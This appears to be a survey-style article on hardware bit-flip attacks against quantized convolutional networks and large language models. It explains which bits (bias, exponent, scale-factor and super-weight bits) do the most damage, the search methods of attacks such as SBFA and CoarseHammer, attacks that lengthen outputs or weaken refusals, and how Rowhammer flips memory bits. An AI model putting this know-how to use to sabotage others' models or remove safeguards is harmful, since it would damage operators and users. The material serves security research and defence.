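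Software often stores biases as 32-bit integers, even when the weights have only 8 bits, because of how chips do integer arithmetic. A chip multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, because the total could overflow a shorter one. One step of that total equals the scale of the weights times the scale of the inputs. If the bias uses the same step, the chip can add it directly. The extra precision takes little memory, since biases are a tiny part of a network, and a coarsely rounded bias would shift every output of its neuron by the same amount.

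Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.01 and the inputs a scale of 0.02. One step of the total is then worth 0.0002, and a bias of 0.1 is stored as 500. Flipping the bit worth 2¹⁰ steps changes the bias by about 0.2. The change is about 210 for the bit worth 2²⁰ steps and about 215,000 for the bit worth 2³⁰. If the layer's 8-bit outputs also have a scale of 0.02, they can't exceed 2.54. A change of 2¹⁴ steps, about 3.3, is more than that, so flipping any of the top 18 of the bias's 32 bits can push the output to one end of its range.

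A damaged bias has a wide effect because the neuron adds it to every sum. In a convolutional network, all of a channel (the output of one filter at every position in the image) shares one bias, so the whole channel gets stuck at the end of its range whatever the image shows. By contrast, the effect of a damaged weight depends on the size of the input it multiplies.

By this reasoning, the sign of the bias should matter too. Flipping any high bit except the sign bit changes a 0 to a 1 in a small positive bias, which drives the channel to its maximum, but changes a 1 to a 0 in a small negative bias, which drives it to its minimum. If ReLU follows, that minimum is 0, and the network loses only one channel, which may well have little effect on accuracy.

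Abumandour and colleagues compared the effects of bit flips in biases and in 8-bit parameters across six convolutional networks. For each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's biases), they ran 200 trials, flipping one random bit in each, and averaged the squared change in the network's scores before softmax. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median 8-bit tensor, depending on the network. Because the changes are squared, the scores themselves typically moved about 8 to 110 times as far.

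Damage from flips in high-precision numbers also spread further through the network. In ResNet18, a typical flip in a high-precision number changed 54% of the intermediate activations by more than 10% and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A typical flip in an 8-bit weight changed 1% of the activations that much and didn't lower accuracy.

### Random flips in the right place

Abumandour and colleagues' attack, CoarseHammer, flips random bits within the high-precision numbers. The attacker needs to know which parts of the network hold these numbers, but not the value of any parameter. They first tested the attack under ideal placement, where every bit the attacker selects flips. Faulty memory does not guarantee this.

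The experiments used six convolutional networks and four language models. Four of the convolutional networks classified CIFAR-10 images, one recognised spoken commands, and one decided whether a picture contained a person. The language models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and answered four-option multiple-choice exam questions, where chance is 25%. A run counted as a success if accuracy fell to chance or below.

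At least 89.8% of the 1,000 runs on each convolutional network succeeded within 32 flips, and at least 81.5% of the 200 runs on each language model succeeded within 64. The median successful run needed 14 flips on ResNet50, the most resistant of the convolutional networks, and 24 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most resistant language model.

Random flips did far less damage when they could land on any parameter. After as many as 64 flips, median accuracy had hardly changed in five of the six convolutional networks, and no language model fell to chance in more than 12.5% of its runs. The sixth convolutional network, the speech network, fell to chance in 33.4% of runs. It is so small that biases take up 9.7% of its parameter bits, so random flips hit them more often than in the other networks.

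Flipping random bits of the right numbers even took fewer flips than a careful search of the weights. On four of the convolutional networks, the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues needed between 6 and 19 flips to reach chance accuracy, while the median successful run of CoarseHammer needed only two to four. Rakin and colleagues designed their search to consider only the bits of the quantized weights, so it never tries the most damaging flips.

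This is another reason to be careful with the earlier count of zero vulnerable parameters. Hong and colleagues describe converting all of LeNet-5's parameters to 8-bit integers, so their biases were probably 8-bit too. Zhang and colleagues also gave biases the same width as weights. Both results therefore apply to networks stored almost entirely as small integers, but widely used software doesn't store networks that way. PyTorch, for example, keeps the biases of its quantized layers in floating point.

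### Are normalization layers fragile?

Findings about normalization layers seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues found that flipping bits in some of these layers' values did negligible damage. When Sun and colleagues changed ten weights at a time, normalization layers were the most sensitive part of two networks. CoarseHammer targets normalization weights in language models.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the numbers in a normalization layer as alike. Leaving out a tiny constant, batch normalization computes

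output = γ × (x − μ) ÷ √v + β

for each channel, where x is the incoming value. The mean μ and the variance v are running statistics, which the network records during training. The multiplier γ and the offset β are learned, like ordinary weights.

Hong and colleagues were describing the running statistics, and their result is easy to explain for the variance. If the variance v is 0.25, flipping its highest exponent bit makes it about 8.5 × 10³⁷. Dividing by the square root of that number reduces the signal to almost nothing, so the channel always outputs β, much as if it had been pruned.

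The mean is harder to explain. If μ and γ are positive, an exponent flip in μ makes the output a very large negative number, which ReLU turns into 0. But if μ is negative and γ is positive, the output should become a very large positive number and do as much harm as a corrupted weight. The published evidence isn't strong enough to settle this. Excluding the normalization parameters from the count for InceptionV3 raised the share of vulnerable parameters by only 0.02%.

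Sun and colleagues, by contrast, made deliberately chosen changes of a fixed size, presumably to the learned numbers, γ and β. The running statistics can be robust to exponent flips even if γ and β are sensitive to these fixed-size changes.

Before an integer-only convolutional network runs, software usually merges batch normalization into the layer before it. Each weight w of that layer becomes γw ÷ √v, and if the layer had no bias, it gains the bias β − γμ ÷ √v. The memory no longer holds μ, v, γ and β as separate numbers, so an attacker cannot flip their bits. Their combined effect is stored in the 8-bit weights and the 32-bit biases, and the dangerous flips are those in the biases.

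Many language models use a simpler kind of normalization that has no running statistics. It divides a list of signals by their overall size, recalculated for each token, and then multiplies each signal by a learned weight. The official quantized files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep these weights in float32, so these weights still have exponent bits.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If only the highest exponent bit of a float32 number were dangerous, a random flip would have a 1 in 32 chance of hitting such a bit. An attacker would then have a 50% chance of success after 22 flips and an 87% chance after 64. These figures are close to the results for the language models that were hardest to damage with CoarseHammer.

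### Four-bit weights and scale factors

Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights doesn't reduce the largest change a single bit flip can cause. A flip can move a 4-bit weight by at most 8 steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight, but each step is much larger. If the largest weight in the layer is stored as 7 in 4 bits and 127 in 8 bits, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 8/7 (1.14) times that largest weight in 4 bits and 128/127 (1.01) times in 8 bits. A random flip also moves a 4-bit weight about twice as far on average, because a larger share of its bits are high-order bits.

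The experiments don't show that the number of bits per weight makes a large difference. Rakin and colleagues found no clear relation between it and the number of flips needed. Zhang and colleagues report that networks with fewer bits per weight tended to be more robust, but the gap was small. In one test, which allowed slight changes to the image as well as up to four flipped bits in a single parameter, the tool proved 39 of 40 cases safe with 4-bit weights and 37 with 8-bit weights.

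CoarseHammer worked about as well on lower-precision networks, because their most fragile numbers had not changed. With 4-bit weights, Abumandour and colleagues brought ResNet8 to chance accuracy in 98.7% of runs, ResNet18 in 94.6% and Llama-3.2-3B in 96%. Single-bit weights may be an exception for attacks that search the weights. Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier result in which binary weights raised the average number of flips that the Bit-Flip Attack needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. Even then, the high-precision numbers have to stay as they are, because making them binary would reduce accuracy too much.

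Scale factors are another possible weak point. A stored integer gives a weight's value only when combined with a scale factor, and one scale factor may serve a whole layer, a channel or a small block of weights. If a layer's scale factor is a float32 number smaller than 1, flipping its highest exponent bit multiplies every weight in the layer by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

With smaller blocks, a damaged scale factor affects fewer weights, but the format needs more scale factors. Suppose a format stores one float16 scale for every 32 four-bit weights. Each block then takes up 144 bits, 128 for the weights and 16 for the scale. One of these is the scale's highest exponent bit, and flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies all 32 weights by 65,536. In an ordinary float16 network, one bit in 16 is a highest exponent bit, so the format makes these bits nine times rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

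This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than measurement. Rakin and colleagues searched only the integers, and the proofs by Zhang and colleagues cover weights and biases but not scale factors. One result for language models may be a clue. Less than 0.04% of their parameter bits lay outside the quantized weights, so 64 random flips would hit one of those bits in only about 2.5% of runs. Yet up to 12.5% of the runs with random flips ended at chance accuracy, so most of that damage must have come from the quantized weights. Perhaps a few integers are unusually important, or some flips hit scale factors stored alongside the integers, but both explanations are guesses.

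### What quantization protects against

Storing weights as small integers protects best against a few random bit flips that are equally likely to hit any stored parameter bit. The protection depends on the share of those bits that belong to small integers, which ranged from 90.3% to 99.8% in the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. Ten random flips have about a 2% chance of hitting at least one high-precision number when that share is 99.8%, and a 64% chance when it is 90.3%.

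If an attacker can choose which bits to flip, quantization only raises the number of flips needed, and only when the attacker targets the quantized weights alone. One flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, but that limit doesn't apply to a 32-bit bias or a floating-point scale factor, and it doesn't cap how much accuracy the network can lose.

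## Are large language models as easy to break?

Researchers have ruined language models with up to 14 billion weights by flipping one well-chosen bit. Some models fail when a single weight is set to zero, a change that usually does no harm. They are this fragile despite their size. A language model with 7 billion weights has more than 250 times as many as ResNet-50, and the larger language models can lose half of their weights with little effect on accuracy.

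### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues described individual weights whose removal raises a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. One weight can matter this much because its effect carries into later parts of the model. A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the list. Part of the correction comes from a matrix of weights called the down projection, where super weights occur. A super weight multiplies a large input, so it adds a huge number, called a spike, at one position in the list. Later blocks add to the list without replacing it, so the spike remains in their input.

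Suppose the list has 2,048 numbers of size about 1, and a super weight of 0.8 with an input of 500 adds 400 to one of them. Before using the list, the next block divides it by its overall size (the square root of the average square), which is now 8.9 instead of 1. The other 2,047 numbers shrink to about 0.11, and the later blocks were trained on numbers of that size. Setting the super weight to zero removes the spike, so the other numbers arrive about nine times as large as usual.

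The same weights matter regardless of the input text. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, and recorded which weights caused the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample.

They then zeroed the super weights that Mengxia Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. The table shows the effect on perplexity and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

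| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before (%) | ARC-Easy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but the model still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. To answer correctly, a model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the other options, which it can do even if it can no longer write a sensible sentence.

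A single bit flip can have almost the same effect as setting a weight to zero. A bfloat16 weight of 0.83 has the exponent bits 01111110. Changing the second of these from 1 to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, to about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰. In the digit-recognition networks of Hong and colleagues, flips from 1 to 0 did no serious damage, but in Mistral-7B one such flip in the right weight should destroy the model.

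Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models for which they had no list of super weights: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two smaller Llama 3.2 models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. In each, they set the two largest down-projection weights to zero, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models. The evidence is weak, because they chose weights by size rather than by whether they cause spikes. A weight's contribution depends on its input as well as its size. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them had no effect. These models may have no super weights, or the test may have missed them.

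Smaller changes to super weights can also do harm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 highest-ranked super weights of OLMo-1B, ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. The training was meant to improve the model, and training of this kind changed the weights by only about 8% on average. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%, although they ran that comparison only once.

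### From three flips to one

In 2024, Sanjay Das and colleagues introduced AttentionBreaker, an early attack on models with billions of weights. It uses a search algorithm called GenBFA. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that the attack used three bit flips to lower the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 67.3% to 0% on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that the model's perplexity rose from 12.6 to about 470,000.

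The search first finds the layer most sensitive to damage, then tries damaging groups of weights within it. GenBFA, an evolutionary algorithm, repeatedly combines and varies the most promising groups, looking for smaller and smaller ones that still destroy the model's accuracy.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips to one. They also required the damaged weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights of its layer. This rules out the enormous values that an exponent flip can produce, which are easy to notice and often make the program stop with an error.

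The method scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that one permitted bit flip can make. In the network with three weights, w₁ is 0.15625 and its gradient is −3. If the layer's weights range from −1 to 1, flipping the highest exponent bit is not allowed. The largest permitted change is 0.469, which comes from flipping the exponent bit worth 2 and raises the weight to 0.625. The score is therefore 3 × 0.469, or about 1.41.

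The score ignores whether the gradient predicts a rise or a fall in the loss. In the example, the gradient predicts a fall, but the flip overshoots and raises the loss from 0.06 to 6.6. Guo and colleagues therefore use the score only to pick 100 candidates, then flip each one and measure the model's accuracy. The search also skips weights whose gradients are too small to produce a high score. In Qwen3-14B, it calculated scores for only 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights.

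The table gives their results on MMLU. A critical flip is a single flip that pushes accuracy below 25%. In the 8-bit tests shown, the search could change only the 8-bit integers.

| Model | Bfloat16: accuracy before and after one flip (%) | Bfloat16: critical flips found | 8-bit: accuracy before and after (%) | 8-bit: critical flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 → 0 | 53 | 48 → 0 | 2 |
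| Qwen3-4B | 69 → 0 | 15 | 71 → 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 → 0 | 8 | 63 → 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 → 0 | 38 | 67 → 5 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68 → 0 | 52 | 69 → 0 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72 → 0 | 22 | 64 → 4 (five flips) | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 → 0 | 40 | 79 → 8 | 2 |

Each figure is the best of three runs and comes from only 100 questions. Guo and colleagues also chose the flip using the same questions they used to measure its effect. This could exaggerate a small drop, but it can't explain a fall from 77 correct answers to none.

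Storing weights as small integers reduced the number of critical flips but rarely removed them all. Across MMLU and a second test, which involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single flip of an 8-bit integer succeeded in 11 of 14 cases. When the search also included the numbers that stay in floating point, it succeeded in all 14. CoarseHammer, the attack that flips random bits in those numbers, exploits the same weakness.

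Many of the critical flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were in the down projection of one early layer, the kind of matrix where super weights occur. The model is one of five that seemed unaffected when Subramanian and colleagues removed each model's largest weights, so their test missed some of its weak points. Protecting only that matrix would not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded it from the search, they still found 18 critical flips, mostly in the down projection of the layer before it.

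Other results show how much the choice of bits matters. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, after which 94% of the model's film-review answers were still correct. Their own method reduced that score to zero with one flip. They also ran the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues on an 8-bit Llama 3 8B model, and its MMLU score fell to 0% after three flips, the same number as with GenBFA.

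Yan, Lu and colleagues (October 2025) make more dramatic claims on weaker evidence in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They report that flipping one bit lowered a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, but those figures appear only in the abstract. Their search estimates how much each bit affects the model's output, uses gradients to narrow the list, and keeps the 15 highest-ranked bits. Average accuracy was 5.2% for the most damaging group, compared with 57.3% for randomly chosen bits. However, their description of this experiment refers to "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear whether the results are for single flips.

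### Testing candidate bits one at a time

Attack papers usually report the best flip or combination that a search found. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm individual bits do. They took the top 64 bits that each of five methods picked in three models, flipped each bit separately and restored the model before the next test.

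Two of the methods, Deep Neural Lesion and 1P-DNL, come from Galil and colleagues. GDF looks for weights that are multiplied by unusually large activations. The other two are progressive bit search and AttentionBreaker. The table shows how many of the 64 flips caused a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of at least 0.1 on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
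| Deep Neural Lesion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |

Most of the bits from the first three methods did little damage when flipped alone, while nearly all of AttentionBreaker's bits were harmful in two of the models. This doesn't refute the attacks that use several flips. Progressive bit search, for example, picks each bit after its earlier flips have already damaged the model, so a later bit may be harmless in an intact model.

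How Wang and colleagues stored the weights may have made single flips more harmful. They converted only the matrix under attack to 8-bit integers and used one scale factor for all of it. Flipping the top bit of any weight therefore changes it by about the size of the largest weight in the matrix. In OLMo-1B, super weights are on average 58 times as large as their neighbours, so in a matrix that contains one, a single flip could make an ordinary weight about as large. If every row had its own scale factor, this could happen only in rows that already contained a super weight.

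Gemma-2-2B was largely resistant, although progressive bit search still found three bits that each caused a RAD of at least 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the outliers in its activations (signals far larger than the rest) may differ from those in the other models, but they did not test this. The idea fits what we know about super weights, since a model without large outliers would have fewer single points of failure. It also fits the results for Gemma3-12B, the only model in which Guo and colleagues found no critical flip among the 8-bit integers in either test.

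But there are other possible explanations. Gemma 2 rescales the result of each attention and feed-forward step before adding it to the list, which may limit the effect of one damaged weight. The searches may also have missed the most damaging bits. Sixty-four bits per method is a tiny sample of the roughly 20 billion in the model, and Deep Neural Lesion and 1P-DNL searched only the first five blocks. To test the outlier hypothesis, one could measure the outliers in many models and check whether they predict the damage, or remove the outliers from one model and repeat the attack.

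### How scoring changes the result

Only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips in Llama-2-7B caused a RAD of 0.5 or more, compared with 62 in Mistral-7B. It would be easy to conclude that Llama-2-7B is far more robust, but the difference comes mostly from the measure. The undamaged Llama-2-7B answered 47.1% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model reduced to guessing has a RAD of

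(47.1 − 25) ÷ 47.1 = 0.47

Llama-2-7B would have to score below chance to reach a RAD of 0.5. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so its RAD at chance is 0.61, and it passes 0.5 while still scoring 32%. Perplexity, however, rose above 1,000 after 61 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B and after 48 in Mistral-7B.

Scoring rules also explain how one experiment can report 0% accuracy and another about 25% for similar damage. With 60 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits flipped, Llama-2-7B's most likely next token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. If Wang and colleagues had counted those answers as wrong, accuracy would have been 10% at most and the RAD about 0.79 or more. Nearly all the RADs they report are below 0.5, so they evidently compared only the probabilities of the four letters. Guo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model's output matched the correct one exactly.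 A model that produces only blank lines scores 0% under that rule but could score about 25% if only the four letters' probabilities were compared.

Damage found with one task carries over to others, though the models can keep some of their abilities. Guo and colleagues found flips using MMLU and tested them on other tasks. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 62% to 0% in Qwen3-8B and from 23% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell to 41% in Qwen and 32% in Llama, which is still above chance.

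Wang and colleagues also tested whether the damage carries over to other models. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and developers often build them by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combined model further. This changes many of the language model's weights but not their arrangement. Wang and colleagues took the positions of the bits they had flipped in the three language models and flipped the bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models built from them, without a new search.

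All 64 of AttentionBreaker's bits from Llama-2-7B caused a RAD of at least 0.5 in each of the three vision-language models based on it. For the three based on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 bits did. The increase from one bit to 64 for Llama-2-7B doesn't necessarily mean vision-language models are more fragile, because the questions about images had no fixed list of answers. Chance accuracy was therefore close to zero, and the RAD could rise much further.

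### What broken models write

Damaged models often produce the same output for many different questions. After 53 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips, Llama-2-7B gave the same first token for more than half of the MMLU questions, most often a line break or a blank. In Yan and colleagues' examples of longer answers, one damaged model left a question about quantum mechanics unanswered. Another, asked to name three oceans, kept repeating the same four names, including a "Western Ocean" that doesn't exist.

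The division by overall size that makes super weights important probably also explains some of this repetition. Suppose a damaged weight adds 10,000 to one position in a list of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size. The overall size of the list becomes about 156, so division shrinks the other numbers to about 0.006 and leaves the corrupted one at about 64. Later blocks then receive almost the same list for every question, so the model gives almost the same answer each time.

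Repetition and a large loss of accuracy don't always occur together. Progressive bit search found 18 bits in Llama-2-7B that each made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, and that answer was A for 16 of them. At least 14 of the 18 caused a RAD below 0.1. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the bits found by the same search caused a RAD of 0.5 or more without making any single answer dominate.

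### Answers that run to the limit

A model normally ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence token. If damage makes that token very unlikely, the model keeps writing until it reaches a limit set by the software, and a customer who pays by the token pays for the extra text. *BitHydra* (2025) describes this effect in tests on ten language models with about 1.5 to 16 billion weights. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally wrote about 260 tokens per answer, but after one bit flip it reached the limit of 2,048 on all 100 test prompts.

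Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, produced a similar effect in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and activates only the few with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues found that some experts are much more active when the model is about to end its answer. They flipped bits in the router to lower those experts' scores, so the router activated others instead.

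The table shows the results of attacking experts throughout the model, with three flips for each expert. In the test, the model had to identify the topic of news articles, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Flips | Average increase in length (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 111 | 2,510 | 83.8 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 | 48 | 131 | 85.6 | 75.0 |
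| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 120 | 46,400 | 81.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 75 | 556 | 80.0 | 79.0 |

The percentage for DeepSeek-V2-Lite can be so large because a topic label may be only two tokens long, and an answer that grows from two tokens to about 1,000 has grown by roughly 50,000%. Lin and colleagues say the attack largely preserves the meaning of the output. This is roughly true of three models but not of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose perplexity rose above 5 million on two other tasks.

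With fewer flips, the effect was sometimes small. Six flips targeting only two experts in Mixtral-8x7B made answers to the news test about three times as long, but lengthened summaries of conversations by only 1%.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, describe how researchers have also flipped bits to change a model's answers to selected prompts or weaken its refusals without ruining its general performance.

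### Does size help?

Larger models seem to tolerate widespread damage better. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, 5,000 bit flips left a model with 1.5 billion weights at 4.8% accuracy and one with 70 billion at 58.4%. The largest LLaMA models also lost the least accuracy when pruned. Redundancy helps when damage falls on many weights of ordinary importance.

There is little sign that size protects a model against the worst single bit flip. All the bfloat16 models that Guo and colleagues tested on MMLU, from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, fell to 0% after one flip. In the Qwen3 family, the number of critical flips among the 100 candidates showed no clear trend as size increased: 53, 15, 38 and 40. The smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested was the most resistant. Differences in design and training may matter more than size.

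A random flip is less likely to hit one particular weak point in a larger model. Mistral-7B's single super weight is one of about 7 billion weights, so accidents will rarely affect it, but an attacker who has the weights can find it. Size may not protect a model from random exponent flips, since nearly half of the weights in typical float32 classifiers were vulnerable to them. Guo and colleagues deliberately excluded flips that produce very large values, as exponent flips can, and Wang and colleagues tested 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Neither experiment therefore measured how many of a language model's weights are vulnerable to exponent flips.

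The largest models in these experiments were fairly small. Guo and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights. Galil and colleagues ruined a 30-billion-weight model with two sign flips. The largest model in which Lin and colleagues flipped bits was Mixtral-8x7B. In Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion weights, they only switched experts off directly. This made the model write much longer plans for programming tasks, but it doesn't show that a few bit flips would do the same.

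## What must an attacker know and be able to do?

Researchers made most of the changes described so far by using software to edit copies of networks they controlled. An attacker would have to change weights in the memory of a machine running someone else's network. To do this, the attacker must know which bits to flip and be able to flip them.

### Knowledge and control

White-box attackers know the network's weights, and black-box attackers don't. Hong and colleagues also distinguished a surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at a chosen place in memory, from a blind attacker, who can cause flips but can't choose where they land. The table gives the chance that one flip causes a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1 in the float32 version of VGG16 for ImageNet.

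| | Doesn't know the weights | Knows the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical attacker | 42% | close to 100% |
| Blind attacker | at least 1.3% | at least 1.3% |

A surgical attacker who doesn't know the weights can flip the highest exponent bit of any weight, which does harm in 42% of the weights. Knowing the weights lets the attacker pick a vulnerable one, raising the chance of harm to nearly 100%. A blind attacker gains nothing from this knowledge. In a float32 network, control over which bit flips matters far more than knowledge of the weights, because it makes a flip about 32 times as likely to do harm.

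Knowing which bits to flip matters more when the weights are small integers. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that flipping a single bit of a quantized weight caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. An attacker who can flip any bit but doesn't know which ones matter will usually achieve nothing, at least if the flips hit only the integers.

### What published attacks require

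The table compares ten attacks. Most have appeared earlier, including the Bit-Flip Attack of Rakin and colleagues. DeepHammer carries out a similar search on real hardware. Invisible Hands comes from the 2025 paper of the same name by Almalky, Wang and colleagues. Abumandour and colleagues describe two others: B3FA, which needs only part of the weights, and FrameFlip, which corrupts the mathematical software that runs the network rather than the weights.

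| Attack | Weights | Test data | Architecture | Exact bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's blind attack, float32 | No | No | No | No |
| GPUHammer, float16 | No | No | Only the number format | Only the position within a weight |
| Bit-Flip Attack | Yes | Yes, without labels | Yes | Yes |
| DeepHammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SBFA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep Neural Lesion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
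| B3FA | Part of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invisible Hands | Those of a matching public model | Any public set | Yes | Yes |
| CoarseHammer | No | No | Yes | No |
| FrameFlip | No | No | No | Yes, in the software |

The architecture is the network's design, including the number, type and size of its layers. It is often the easiest item to obtain, because developers publish it or build on a public design. Abumandour and colleagues also cite methods for working it out from a compiled program, from traces a running network leaves on a shared machine, or, for language models, from answers to ordinary queries.

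Some attacks require neither knowledge of the weights nor the ability to flip exact bits, because a large share of the possible targets will work. In a float32 or float16 network, these targets are the highest exponent bits of nearly half the weights. In a quantized network, they are the few numbers kept in a more precise format, which CoarseHammer targets. The other attacks depend on flipping rare bits in a large network, so the attacker must have enough information to find those bits and be able to flip them precisely.

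### Borrowing knowledge from a public model

A network with secret weights may be built from a public one. In transfer learning, a developer takes a published network, called the teacher, keeps most of its layers unchanged and trains the rest for a new task, producing a network called the student. An attacker can download and study the teacher even if the student's owner publishes no weights.

Hong and colleagues tested how well the vulnerable weights in a teacher model predict those in a student model built from it. Their teachers were VGG16 and ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. To make the students, they froze the first ten layers, added a new final layer and trained the models to recognise traffic signs or flowers. They then corrupted 1,000 weights from each layer and compared the damage to teacher and student. Every vulnerable weight they found in the teacher's frozen layers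 was also vulnerable in the student, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers.

The result for the frozen layers makes sense, because the student stores the same weights in the same places as the teacher, and an exponent flip turns each weight into the same enormous value in both models. The overlap of almost half in the retrained layers is less informative, because nearly half of all float32 weights are vulnerable anyway and an overlap of that size could arise by coincidence.

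Almalky and colleagues extend the idea to language models. They call their attack gray-box because the attacker knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights, its data or what its owner uses it for. The attacker instead studies a public model with the same architecture.

The search first finds the layer that most changes the spread (the standard deviation) of the signals passing through it. Within that layer, it scores the weights as the pruning method Wanda does, but picks the highest scores instead of the lowest. It then tries flipping the top bit of each of these weights in the public copy, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process until the copy does no better than chance. Because the search calculates no gradients, it needs about 34 gigabytes of memory for Llama 3 8B instead of about 68.

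Almalky and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The table shows their results for four of these models in 4-bit versions. Random guessing on the MMLU exam questions scores 25%. The perplexity figures are for text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Flips | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 13.8 | 665 |
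| DeepSeek-7B-base | 3 | 41.4 | 24.7 | 16.9 | 236,807 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 50.1 | 23.7 | 11.4 | 4,074 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 24 | 56.9 | 22.9 | 13.8 | 139 |

They chose the bits using only a set of school science questions, yet the damage carried over to the exam questions and the Wikipedia text. When they repeated the search with other public texts and questions, they found nearly the same weights. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's data.

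The evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights is weaker, because no published result involves a victim whose weights differ from the attacker's copy. If the victim is a lightly retrained version of the public model, the attack will probably still work, since light retraining changes most weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues carried damage over from language models to vision-language models, which also suggests this.

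If a company trained its model from scratch, a public model with the same architecture would be of little help to an attacker. One can rearrange the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have their most important weights in the same positions. The attacker would need a public model derived from the same trained weights as the company's model.

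### How Rowhammer flips a bit

The usual kind of computer memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it in every row many times a second. Each access to a row makes the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program accesses the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

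The program never writes to the damaged row and needs no permission to use it, so Rowhammer can cross the barriers that an operating system puts between different users' data. The damage affects only the copy of the network in memory, and reloading the file from disk restores the original weights.

Memory has become easier to disturb as its cells have shrunk. Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer paper cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Most DDR4 memory includes a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

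An attacker can flip only bits stored in weak memory cells, which are scattered through the memory in positions that differ from chip to chip. In one set of tests on 40 DDR4 modules, which Abumandour and colleagues cite, between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits could flip, with a median of 33. To flip a chosen bit of a network, the attacker has to get that bit stored in a weak cell.

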